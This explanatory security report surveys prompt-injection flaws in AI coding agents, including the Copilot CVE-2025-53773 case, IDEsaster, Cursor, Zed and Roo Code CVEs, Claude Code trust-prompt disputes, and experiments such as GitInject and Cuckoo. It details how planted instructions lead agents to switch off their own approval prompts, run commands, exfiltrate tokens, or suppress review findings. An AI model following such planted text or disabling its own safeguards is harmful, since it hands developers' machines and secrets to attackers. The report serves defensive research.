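Besides editing workflows, agents can work inside them, for example to review pull requests or sort new issues. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that used Anthropic's action for Claude Code and more than 1,000 that used Google's for Gemini.

An attacker can mislead such an agent without editing the workflow, by posting an issue, a comment or a pull request that the agent reads while it has access to whatever the job received. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) showed that even instruction files in an unmerged pull request could mislead an agent this way. What the attacker could gain still depends on the trigger rules. A `pull_request` run from a fork has no stored secrets, but a run that starts when somebody opens an issue or posts a comment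 can have them.

The defences are different, because the workflow file may be exactly what the team intended. They concern who can give the agent text and what its job can access. Wiz found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions check by default that whoever triggers them has write access to the repository, while most others leave this check to the workflow's author. Wiz also found that models were careful with secrets named in the workflow, but could overlook credentials that an earlier login step had saved to a file on the runner.

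An attack of this kind normally gives access for one job. If the agent can push changes, though, it can leave an edited build script or another control file for later runs, which can make the access lasting. Anthropic's action could push changes by default when Wiz examined it.

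## The 2025 flaw that let Copilot switch off its own approval prompts

In June 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Microsoft that GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts by editing a project's settings file. He described the attack in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The flaw is CVE-2025-53773 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws.

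### From a comment in a file to a shell command

Rehberger was looking at Copilot's agent mode in VS Code when he noticed that it could create and change files in the open project without asking. The edits went straight to disk, whereas many other editors first show the developer a proposed change to approve. He then searched for project settings that an attacker would want to change, and found one for `.vscode/settings.json`:

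```
"chat.tools.autoApprove": true
```

With this line in place, Copilot could run shell commands, browse the web and use its other tools without confirmation. Developers call this YOLO ("you only live once") mode. VS Code labelled the setting experimental but included it in the editor's standard version, so the attack didn't require a test version.

In his demonstration, Rehberger put instructions in a source file and asked Copilot about that file. Copilot followed the instructions and added the line to the settings file, which it would create, along with its folder, if they didn't exist. VS Code applied the new setting immediately, and Copilot ran a command that opened the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started any program. The instructions could also tell Copilot to choose a command to suit the operating system. The setting worked on Windows, macOS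 and Linux, and Rehberger published videos of the attack on Windows and macOS.

The developer only had to ask a question about a file. Rehberger used a source file because that was easiest to test, but any other route for prompt injection would also have worked. In another demonstration, the hijacked Copilot downloaded malware and connected the machine to a server that could send it more commands. He also argued that such malware could spread to colleagues by planting the instructions in the developer's other projects.

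A developer might notice strange instructions in a comment, so Rehberger tried writing them in characters that the editor doesn't display. This worked several times, but he cautioned that it was less reliable than visible text. Models often refused such text, some weren't vulnerable to it, and VS Code usually showed a warning about unusual characters.

### Four reasonable choices

Copilot asked before running most commands but not before editing project files, and there were reasons to treat the two differently. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, by a researcher who tested Copilot for the company, calls confirmation prompts the primary defence against prompt injection but says that confirming every action would be tedious. An edit to ordinary code also does nothing until somebody runs the code.

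Copilot could freely edit a file that controlled when it had to ask for approval. Anyone who could get Copilot to change that file could therefore get it to run commands without asking, so the approval prompts for commands gave no more protection than the rules for edits.

The attack depended on four design choices, and each had a sensible purpose.

| Design choice | Why it was reasonable | What would have happened otherwise |
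|---|---|---|
| Copilot saved edits before the developer reviewed them | It often changes several files step by step, and the developer can undo the changes | The new line would have had no effect until she accepted it |
| A project's own file could turn on auto-approval | Teams use project files to share settings | Copilot would have had to edit a file outside the project |
| VS Code applied changed settings at once | People expect a new font or colour to appear straight away | She would have had some time to notice the line |
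| Auto-approval covered every tool, including the terminal | Developers were tired of clicking | Copilot would still have asked before running the command |

VS Code did show the developer each edit, with buttons to keep or undo it, but the GitHub researcher points out that "keep" did nothing because the file had already changed.

He had found the same weakness in a different way in late May 2025, about a month before Rehberger's report. He posted an issue containing malicious instructions and asked Copilot about it. Copilot changed his settings so that the entry for GitHub's MCP server started the calculator instead. VS Code reloaded the entry, and the calculator opened before he could review the edit. He considered this attack easier to notice than the data thefts he had also demonstrated, since the changed file was visible in the editor.

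That edit changed his personal settings file, which is outside any project. So letting only the user's own file turn on auto-approval wouldn't have been enough at the time, because Copilot could write to that file too.

Some users wanted auto-approval. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) describes a social media exchange in which someone complained that clicking "Continue" felt like a full-time job. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, replied by recommending `chat.tools.autoApprove`. This was about two weeks before Rehberger reported the flaw.

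Some uses of the setting were fairly safe. Karpiniec (2025), in *Getting YOLO mode in GitHub Copilot with VS Code*, describes turning it on for a small project in a Codespace, a development machine that GitHub hosts in the cloud. He thought the worst a malicious agent could do there was wreck one private repository. A developer can sensibly accept that risk on his own machine, but Rehberger's attack let an outsider turn the setting on without the developer's consent.

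VS Code's *User and workspace settings* lists four settings that a project can't control because they name programs for the editor to run, such as the path to Git. The auto-approval setting doesn't name a program, which may be why nobody put it in the same category. But once the editor included an agent with a terminal, that setting was at least as powerful as those four.

### The same pattern in Amp

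Rehberger found a closely related flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, in early July 2025. He published it on 5 August, a week before the Copilot flaw became public, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*.

Amp kept its list of pre-approved commands in the user's personal VS Code settings file. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* calls this a good approach in general, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Amp could write outside that folder without the user's approval. A hijacked Amp could add commands to its own approved list, or add an MCP server to the same file, and Amp would start the server immediately. In the demonstration, the malicious instructions were in a comment in a short C program, and Amp followed them when asked to explain the file.

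Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days. In both products the agent could write to the file that set its own limits, and the file's location made little difference. Researchers have since found similar flaws in other products.

### The official record, and the product it names

Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced the attack and asked follow-up questions. A few weeks later, it told him that it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix on 12 August.

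The CVE Program's catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity, which counts as high. The score combines the possible damage with the ease of the attack. The flaw got the maximum for damage, 5.9, because an attacker could read, change or destroy anything the developer could. It got 1.8 out of 3.9 for ease: the attack was simple and the attacker needed no account on the machine, but a user had to act first. If no user action had been needed, the score would have been 8.4.

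Microsoft's advisory of the same title (2025) says the user must trigger the payload in the application. In Rehberger's demonstration, this only required asking Copilot about a file. The advisory also explains that "remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location, while the score treats the attack as local because the code runs on the victim's machine.

Microsoft credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, and Ari Marzuk, who found the flaw independently. Counting GitHub's own researcher, at least four people had found the underlying weakness by that summer, so an attacker could presumably have found it too.

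Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code, but the catalogue entry and Microsoft's advisory list only Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate, older program, so a company that checked its computers against the entry could miss old copies of VS Code. The entry also classifies the flaw as command injection, a broad category for programs that fail to filter text before using it in a command. Its description does not indicate that an agent changed its own permissions.

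According to Rehberger, the August release fixed the problem. Neither he nor Microsoft describes the fix, and the advisory names no fixed version of VS Code, so it is hard to tell exactly when VS Code users became safe from this attack. The GitHub researcher wrote that a further protection, a prompt before edits to sensitive files such as configuration files, was still only in the test version. The prompt reached the regular version on 11 September, 30 days after the advisory.

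### What VS Code changed

The 11 September release also renamed the setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`. VS Code now shows a warning the first time auto-approval is about to take effect, so that the user can back out. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) calls the warning "deservedly scary-looking".

The reasons given there were that people had been turning the setting on without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. VS Code didn't carry the old value over to the new name, so everyone who wanted auto-approval had to turn it on again. This should also have disabled any `chat.tools.autoApprove` line that an attacker had planted earlier, at least for people who installed the update.

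Microsoft and GitHub have since made auto-approval easier to use and given companies more control over it. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that users could turn it on by typing `/yolo` or `/autoApprove` in the chat, and suggested combining it with a sandbox for terminal commands. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, those commands now affect only the current session, while the global setting applies to every project the user opens. VS Code's documentation recommends the session-only option for anyone who doesn't need auto-approval everywhere.

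The global setting is off by default, and its entry in VS Code's *AI settings reference* warns that it "disables critical security protections". Since June 2026, companies have been able to block it through a central policy, which GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced for VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* explains that users can't turn the VS Code setting back on while the policy applies. In the command-line tool, the policy blocks the broadest options but leaves some narrower ones available.

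### Can a project's file still turn it on?

A project's settings probably can't override the user's global auto-approval setting, although VS Code's documentation doesn't confirm this. Project settings normally override the user's own, but VS Code makes an exception for application-wide settings related to security. Global auto-approval seems to be one of these, since it applies to every project. The documentation doesn't include it among the four settings it lists as unavailable to projects, but that list covers only settings that name a program to run, so the omission is little reason to think projects can change it.

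Karpiniec reported in November 2025 that the setting had no effect in his Codespace when it was in the settings file on his own computer, and he had to put it in the remote machine's file. This is slight evidence that the setting belongs to a machine and not to a project, but he doesn't mention trying the project's file.

If this reading is right, a hijacked agent would now have to change the user's personal settings file. VS Code asks for approval before an agent edits files outside the project, and the user should then also see the warning about auto-approval. That warning helps less if the user has already accepted it on that machine. An agent might also try to change the file with a shell command. VS Code requires approval when it detects a command writing outside the project, but Microsoft acknowledges that this detection is limited and recommends using a sandbox when prompt injection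 is a concern.

A project might still be able to loosen narrower rules, such as which terminal commands need approval. In current Copilot sessions, VS Code takes these rules from the user's settings, not the project's. An older type of session, scheduled for removal in February 2027, still allows some project-wide approvals.

### Other files with the same effect

When Microsoft asked Rehberger whether he had anything to add, he looked further and found that Copilot could do the same with other files, by writing a command into `.vscode/tasks.json` or adding a fake MCP server. He later noticed that when developers use several agents in one project, one agent could edit another's settings, which are often in the project folder too. It could, for example, approve a shell command or add an MCP server for the other agent. That agent might then run the attacker's command even if Copilot's own prompts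 were working.

Fixing the auto-approval setting doesn't protect these files. Rehberger preferred a more general remedy in which the agent couldn't change any file until a person approved the change. That would have stopped all these variants if the person read the changes, but it would also have brought back much of the clicking that developers had complained about.

These protections can change, as VS Code's handling of MCP servers shows. VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) introduced a dialog that asked the user to trust a server when it first started after its entry changed. The same release could start changed servers automatically, so the dialog prevented a new command from running unnoticed. By late 2026, servers listed in a trusted project's own files no longer needed that dialog, according to VS Code's security guide. The editor also starts new and changed servers automatically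 by default, according to its settings reference. If an agent adds a server to a trusted project, the main chance to stop it may therefore be the prompt before the edit, which doesn't appear if the user has chosen to allow everything.

### How much one case shows

Rehberger's report is strong evidence that the attack was possible. Microsoft reproduced it, other researchers found it independently, and the software was an ordinary public release.

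Rehberger's test is much weaker evidence about how often an attack would succeed. He doesn't say how many times he tried it or how often it worked. He also wrote the malicious text and then asked the question that made Copilot read it, whereas a real attacker has to write text that works with whatever a developer happens to ask.

The GitHub researcher often had to reword his malicious instructions because the models didn't follow them at first. He eventually misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, though Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist. VS Code ran the models in a way that made their answers to the same text more consistent, so an attack that had worked once was likely to work again. A success rate measured on these 2025 models would be of little use in judging current ones.

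Official records contain no sign that anyone used the flaw against real victims. Microsoft listed it as not exploited when it published the advisory, and judged exploitation "less likely". The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but that was on 13 August 2025, only a day after the flaw became public. In June 2026 an automated statistical forecast attached to the CVE Program entry put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 12%, higher than for roughly 94% of catalogued flaws.

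A real attack might have been difficult to recognise, because Copilot's commands ran under the developer's own account and a hijacked Copilot could have deleted the line from the settings file afterwards.

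## Audits that found the same weakness across products

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk (credited as Marzuk in Microsoft's advisory on the Copilot flaw) reported flaws in many more products than Copilot and Amp. He published the findings under the name IDEsaster, a play on IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor with tools for building and testing. According to The Hacker News, he found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools over six months, 24 of which have CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

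### An old feature does the damage

In Marzouk's attacks, text from the attacker hijacks the agent and makes it write a file with a tool that needs no approval. The editor itself then runs a command or sends out data because of what the file contains, through an ordinary feature that is often much older than the agent.

Such features posed a modest risk when only developers and their colleagues wrote the settings. Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI coding tools treat these features "as inherently safe because they've been there for years".

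Ten of the CVE numbers fall into three patterns. In four cases, including Copilot's, the agent edits a settings file, for example to change which program the editor runs for a routine task. In another three, it overrides settings by editing a `.code-workspace` file, which the editor uses to open several folders together.

The other three leak data without running any command. The agent reads a private file, then writes a JSON file that names a schema on the attacker's server. A schema describes what a JSON file should contain, and the editor downloads it to check the file. The web address it requests can contain the stolen data. Guarding a list of settings files wouldn't necessarily stop this, because almost any JSON file in the project could trigger the download.

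### Roo Code and the PHP checker

Roo Code, a coding agent that works inside VS Code, had a flaw, published in July 2025, that attackers could exploit through `php.validate.executablePath`, the PHP-checker setting from the earlier example. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes the attack.

The developer has turned on auto-approval for "Write", so Roo Code can change files without asking. The attacker's text makes the agent replace the path to PHP with the attacker's command and then create a PHP file. When VS Code tries to check the new file with PHP, it runs the command instead.

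The PHP file doesn't need to contain anything harmful. Removing this one setting wouldn't have been enough, because an attacker could have used other features besides the PHP checker. Roo Code fixed the flaw in version 3.22.6.

The flaw's severity score in the entry is 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for Copilot's. The scorers rated it as a difficult attack over the network that needs no action from the user, and Copilot's as an easy local attack that does need it. The attacks are so similar that the difference probably reflects the scorers' judgement more than the products.

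### The same pattern in Cursor and Zed

Cursor and Zed, two code editors with built-in agents, had related flaws in August 2025. Cursor let its agent write most project files without approval but was stricter about dotfiles, whose names start with a dot. Many settings files and folders are named this way. According to *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, the agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile but not to create a new one, so a project without a settings file was more exposed than a project with one. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes the same gap for Cursor's MCP file.

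Zed required approval, but its agent could bypass the check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025). For people who couldn't update, INCIBE suggests limiting the agent's access to files or not sending it any prompts.

| Flaw | File the agent wrote | Feature that ran the command | Approval needed for the edit | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code, CVE-2025-53536 | `.vscode/settings.json` | The PHP checker, among others | None, if the user had auto-approved writes | 3.22.6 |
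| Cursor, CVE-2025-54130 | A new `.vscode/settings.json` | An editor feature that starts a program named in the settings | None for a new file | 1.3.9 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | A new `.cursor/mcp.json` | The start of an MCP server | None for a new file | 1.3.9 |
| Zed, CVE-2025-55012 | A project configuration file | A project setting that can run commands | Yes, but the agent could bypass it | 0.197.3 |

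The flaws differ mostly in how the agent avoided an approval prompt. According to Roo Code's entry, the user had turned on auto-approval. But The Hacker News notes that agents often write files inside the project without asking by default, so a developer using one of those products could be exposed without having loosened any settings.

This pattern is hard to find in the CVE catalogue, which lists Roo Code's flaw under files accessible to outsiders, Cursor's under improper authorization, Zed's under improper access control and Copilot's under command injection.

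### Audits that looked beyond settings files

Marzouk looked for ways to combine agents with editor features. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents part by part, including how they read files, run commands and ask for approval. They recorded the messages between each agent and its model, watched which settings changed, and read or reverse-engineered the program where they could. The paper doesn't name the products because some vendors were still working on fixes.

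They found 15 security issues. By combining these issues, they could run any command in five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four. Neither attack required the user's approval. In three agents, even a file name could carry the attacker's instructions, because the agent always sent the model a list of the project's files. A developer could import such a file with a third-party library and never open it.

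Only two of the 15 issues involved writing to control files, so protecting those files would have left most of the issues in place. One agent kept its approval setting in the project folder, so it could turn off its own prompts, and another could put a command in `mcp.json`. Five others were errors in how agents split up shell commands to check them, which could hide a harmful command behind an approved one.

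GitHub's own review of VS Code, which found the MCP flaw described earlier, had similar results. The researcher tried to make Copilot do something harmful without a confirmation prompt, and two of the three ways he describes involved no settings file. In both, Copilot read the user's GitHub token from a file and sent it to an outside website. The first used a tool with a faulty check, which accepted an attacker's web address if it contained the right part of a trusted one. The second used a built-in browser meant for testing local sites, which could also open external ones. VS Code now requires confirmation before either tool visits a new address.

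More recent products have the same weakness. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported ways to escape the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In nearly every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. The Next Web reported that vendors had released patches but that Google had downgraded its two findings.

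### How to read the counts

The audits overlap, so adding up their totals would count some flaws more than once. Lee and colleagues overwrote an approval setting with the same name as Copilot's, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, and the vendor told them it already knew about the problem. This is almost certainly the flaw that Rehberger reported and Marzouk also found.

CVE counts are a poor way to compare the security of products. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, lists 26 cases of command injection in 16 coding tools, with at least one in each. Only seven have CVE numbers, including some not yet public. Claude Code has two of the seven, while Cursor has none despite three findings. A product with many CVEs may have a careless design, or its maker may publish more of what researchers report.

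In their audit, Lee and colleagues count an agent as exploitable if at least one malicious prompt leads to a command being run or files being stolen, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

The audits provide even less evidence about real attacks. As with Copilot's flaw, CISA recorded no exploitation of Roo Code's flaw, but it did so only a day after the Roo Code flaw became public.

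A clean result doesn't mean that a product is safe. Lee and colleagues couldn't get a complete attack to work in three of their eight agents, but they could study some products only from outside because part of the program ran on the vendor's servers. The audits give only a reason to suspect products that nobody tested, though it is a fairly good reason given Marzouk's claim that his methods affected every AI IDE he tried.

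### When the downloaded project brings the settings

In the cases so far, the agent made the harmful edit. Researchers have also reported flaws in which the settings come with a project and no agent edits anything. News reports often group the two because they involve the same files.

In Claude Code, for example, a project's settings file could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address it sends requests to. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) explains that Claude Code read this setting and began sending requests before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those requests could include the user's API key, the credential that identifies and bills their account. The user only had to download the project and start Claude Code in it, and the attacker didn't need to mislead the model.

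In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report finding this flaw and two others. With a stolen key, they could read, add and delete files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. In another test, the project's settings approved the project's own MCP server, and the server's command ran before they could answer the trust question, opening the calculator on top of the dialog. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes other ways a project could run code before the user trusted it.

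Anthropic fixed the API key flaw in version 2.0.65 by holding back all requests until the user has answered the trust question. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe only this delay, and Backslash Security agrees, though some accounts say the fix stopped projects from changing the address. The setting apparently still works once the user trusts the folder, so a hijacked agent that could edit the settings file might use it too, after the user has already given that trust.

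Zed had both kinds of flaw, and fixing one didn't fix the other. Its August 2025 fix stopped the agent from writing a configuration file without approval. In November, the security company Mindgard found that Zed would still start an MCP server listed in a project's own settings without asking the user. The same settings could choose a language server, a program that helps the editor check code in a particular language, and Zed would run it when the user opened a matching file. Mindgard's *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure* praises Zed for taking an extra week to fix related problems that Mindgard hadn't reported. The fix came out on 17 December, 31 days after Zed received the details.

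### Does trusting a folder mean accepting its settings?

Vendors have mostly fixed flaws that let settings take effect before the user trusts a folder, but they disagree with researchers about what should happen after the user trusts it. Suppose a developer trusts a project in January, and in July an attacker steals a colleague's account and changes the command in an MCP entry. When the developer downloads the latest version of the project and opens her agent, the agent runs the new command without asking her again.

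Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports without treating it as a flaw. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic replied that trusting a project includes trusting what goes into it later, and that teams should rely on code review. OpenAI worried that asking after every change would tire users until they approved everything. Google said the behaviour was intended.

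Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reprints a fuller answer that Anthropic gave to a similar report. Anthropic said it "places the security boundary at the trust decision", and that this decision also covers branches the user later checks out. It pointed out that VS Code's trust prompt works the same way.

This argument has considerable merit. Teams share settings on purpose, and Claude Code's documentation describes engineers checking in the list of allowed MCP servers with their code. The earlier objection that all code executes also applies here, since a second question about one file won't do much to protect a developer who is going to build the project anyway.

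But the argument assumes that the developer will read the change or at least decide to run something. In the Immersive Labs example, a maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request switches to its branch and opens Claude Code to help. The command in the branch's MCP file runs before he has typed anything or read a line, whereas a Makefile's commands would not run until he typed `make`. Advice to rely on code review is not much use to him, because starting the review runs the code.

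The reply also depends on people knowing what they have agreed to. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents in *TrustFall*. All four had "trust" as the default answer and started a project's MCP servers after the user accepted.

- Gemini CLI listed the servers by name.
- Cursor's command-line agent warned about MCP servers in general.
- Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool didn't mention them.

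Claude Code's earlier prompt mentioned MCP servers and let the user trust the folder with them turned off, but version 2.1 removed both the mention and the option. Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, if a project's settings would turn off its permission checks. Adversa AI argues that an MCP server deserves at least as much caution, because it runs outside Claude Code's control with all the user's access. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different things and that the extra warning was an additional layer of defence.

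A CI service has no user present to answer a trust prompt. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's official GitHub action skips the prompt and turns on the project's MCP servers automatically, so a pull request that adds a server can run a command on the runner. The defence that the user trusted the folder is weak here, because no user made that decision. The team that set up the workflow chose to run an agent on other people's pull requests, but it may not have realised that this would also start programs that those pull requests add.

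Mindgard and Immersive Labs propose much the same remedy, in which the agent stores a fingerprint of each settings file that can run commands and asks the user again if the fingerprint changes. Mindgard thinks these prompts would be rare, because the files often stay the same for months, and notes that Codex already calculates a fingerprint. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would click through the prompts anyway.

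Cursor made a similar change in 2025. It had linked approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the command. Cursor treated this as a flaw and released a fix within 13 days. Mindgard also cites VS Code as a product that asks for approval again, but VS Code has since moved away from that rule for trusted projects, so the industry hasn't settled on the rule.

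The vendors' argument is weakest for edits by a hijacked agent. A developer who trusts a project arguably trusts its contributors, but not whoever wrote a web page her agent happened to read. Most vendors seem to accept this, since the makers of Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed all fixed flaws of that kind. But Claude Code's maker responded to Marzouk's findings with a security warning, and some of the vendors that Lee and colleagues contacted called the behaviour intended, partly because the user starts the task that leads to the attack.

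A fingerprint check would also catch some of these edits, because it detects changes to the file no matter who made them. But it would catch them only when the agent next started, which is too late for a setting that takes effect immediately, as Copilot's did.

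## Experiments with hijacked agents, and a survey of developers

The flaws and audits described so far show that hijacked agents could write harmful lines into control files, but not how often this would happen or whether a developer at the keyboard would have any reason to object. Since 2025, several groups have planted instructions in installation guides, pull requests and project files and recorded what agents did with them. One group also asked developers which edits they would leave to an agent.

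### A tampered installation guide

For their Cuckoo Attack paper of September 2025, Liu and colleagues copied the repository of a real MCP server and added an instruction to its README to put an extra command in `mcp.json`. They then gave an agent the address of the copy and asked it to install the server. The command ran only when the server next started, and it then downloaded a program that gave the researchers control of the test machine.

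The researchers tried this on nine pairs of agent and editor. The paper's abstract reports success on all nine, but its results table shows the command running in only eight. In the ninth, the harmful line got into the file, but Cursor didn't run it.

| Agent and editor | Approvals needed, auto-approval off | Approvals needed, auto-approval on | Did the command run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline in VS Code | 4 | 0 | Yes |
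| Copilot in VS Code | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Copilot in JetBrains | 4 | No such setting | Yes |
| Augment in JetBrains | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Cursor | 3 | 0 | No |
| Trae | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Windsurf | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Lingma | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Zed | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Liu and colleagues think Cursor rejected the way they had joined the extra command to the real one. That defence is narrow, and another researcher got Cursor to run a command from its MCP file the same summer (CVE-2025-54135, described earlier).

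With auto-approval on, most of the agents completed the attack without asking the developer anything. With it off, the developer had to approve between one and five actions, but not every approval was a real chance to stop the attack. In Cline, only one of the four approvals concerned the malicious instruction.

The developer also had little reason to refuse that approval, because she had asked for the installation, which normally involves editing `mcp.json`. She could have caught the problem only by reading the new entry and knowing what it should contain. She had no warning afterward either, because the real server still started and worked normally.

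Later work suggests that hijacked agents often still complete the user's task. In *SecPO* (2026), researchers trained a model to resist prompt injection and then studied the attacks that still worked. In one set of tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so a completed task is poor evidence that the agent did nothing else. In one example, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation, and the project's README claimed that the tests also required a new helper file with weak cryptography. The agent repaired the installation and added the file.

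In the Cuckoo tests, the models often left out the attacker's command when it seemed unrelated to the software, but they included it when it looked like part of the installation.

The results table shows whether the attack worked on each pair but not how many attempts were made, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. The researchers also acted as the developer and chose the malicious copy themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get somebody to find and use it. Microsoft and ByteDance, which makes Trae, confirmed the problem. The tests used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

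### What developers said they would delegate

The attack works only if a developer lets an agent edit these files, so Liu and colleagues also surveyed developers online. They report 124 participants in the main text and 112 in the appendix, and don't explain the difference.

| Task | Share willing to use an agent, or who had already done so |
|---|---|
| Set up a development environment from a README | 80% |
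| Create or change build files | 74% |
| Update editor settings | 73% |

Participants rated each task from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they had already used an agent for it. The paper doesn't give the minimum score it counted as willing, so the 80% combines people who had done this with people who thought they might, in unknown proportions. These answers don't establish the paper's summary claim that over half of users delegate such tasks.

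The survey asked whether people would allow an agent to "assist" with a task, so a developer could answer yes and still read every line the agent wrote.

The researchers recruited people through developer communities, academic forums and their own professional networks. All of them already used AI coding tools, and people who like such tools may have been more likely to respond. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The researchers sensibly mixed the six questions about configuration with seven about other programming tasks, which made the survey's purpose harder to guess.

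The answers about auto-approval are more worrying. Over 31% said they turned it on for long automated tasks. Of the 64 participants who used it at all, 49 understood the risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it. If that is typical, warning developers about auto-approval won't change much, because most users have already weighed the risk against the convenience.

Ghaleb's study, described earlier, found that about one in fourteen of the agents' pull requests changed CI files. This is compatible with the survey result, since most developers could be happy to delegate a task that rarely comes up.

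### Instruction files in a pull request

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks on agents that run inside CI workflows. They used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times per model. Their tool, GitInject, creates a real GitHub repository, submits the attacker's text, lets the workflow run and checks the outcome.

Not every attack applied to every agent. Of the 23 combinations they tried, 15 worked on at least one model:

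- Attempts to steal credentials worked in 5 of 10 combinations.
- Attempts to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw worked in 5 of 6.
- Attempts to list the owner's private repositories worked in 1 of 3.
- Attempts to run up the owner's bill with a very long pull request worked in all 4.

The most effective attacks used instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`, where a team tells its agents how to work on the project. An outsider adds one of these files to a pull request. The workflow downloads the pull request's version of the project, and the agent loads the file as the team's own guidance before reading the rest of the change.

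In one test, the pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw that could help an attacker guess a secret value. The pull request's `CLAUDE.md` told reviewers to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude followed the instruction and didn't report the flaw.

The location of the attack text mattered more than its wording. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, all 20 versions worked in `CLAUDE.md` and none worked in the pull request's description. The model had apparently learned to treat a stranger's description as untrusted, but it had no way to detect that a stranger had also written the instruction file.

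Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the job token among the downloaded files | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
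| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 | 3 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes itself | 4 | 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Combine the token, command and Markdown changes | 4 | 2 |
| Combine those three and also require trusted contributors | 3 | 0 |

Removing the token takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so it is easy to recommend. Restricting commands does not help when a review misses a flaw, because the agent can miss it without running anything.

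Limiting the agent to trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks, but only because all nine came from outsiders. A developer's own hijacked agent would pass this filter, and Isbarov and colleagues note that the filter does nothing about instruction files already in the repository.

The experiment covers only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. For Google's agent, the researchers also changed the trigger to `pull_request_target`, which gives the run access to secrets. With only five runs, they estimate that an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

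Testing on live workflows changed the results. When the researchers ran a matching set of attacks through three simulated benchmarks, one missed 10 of the 14 that worked on live workflows, and the other two missed all 14. The simulations lacked details such as the token that a real workflow leaves in a file. They could also overstate the risk. In one trial outside the main set, Claude followed instructions in a test log and moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked in all five attempts from the owner's account, but GitHub's rules stopped the workflow from running for an outsider.

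### Settings and Git hooks in "Runaway Reaction"

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) examines agent skills that are harmless alone but can do damage together. For instance, one skill might read a settings file while another sends whatever it receives to an outside address. The researchers drew on 4,000 public skills and tested 70 pairs for each of eight kinds of harm. Two of these, changing an agent's configuration and installing a Git hook, come closer to the edits this report is about.

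In the paper's main results for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, unmodified pairs of skills changed the configuration in 32.9% of trials and installed the hook in 31.4%. After the researchers adjusted both skills to work together, both figures rose to 78.6%.

But agents that made these edits in the trials were largely following the user's instructions, so the figures are weak evidence of whether they would make such edits unasked. In the sample request for the hook task, the user asks the agent to tidy a script and register it as a pre-commit hook. In the one for the configuration task, the user asks it to apply changes to its settings.

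A second set of trials used plainer requests, such as formatting a script for readability or suggesting comments for a person to add later.

| Skills installed | Agent's configuration changed | Git hook installed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, unmodified | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Chosen pairs, unmodified | 21.4% | 15.7% |
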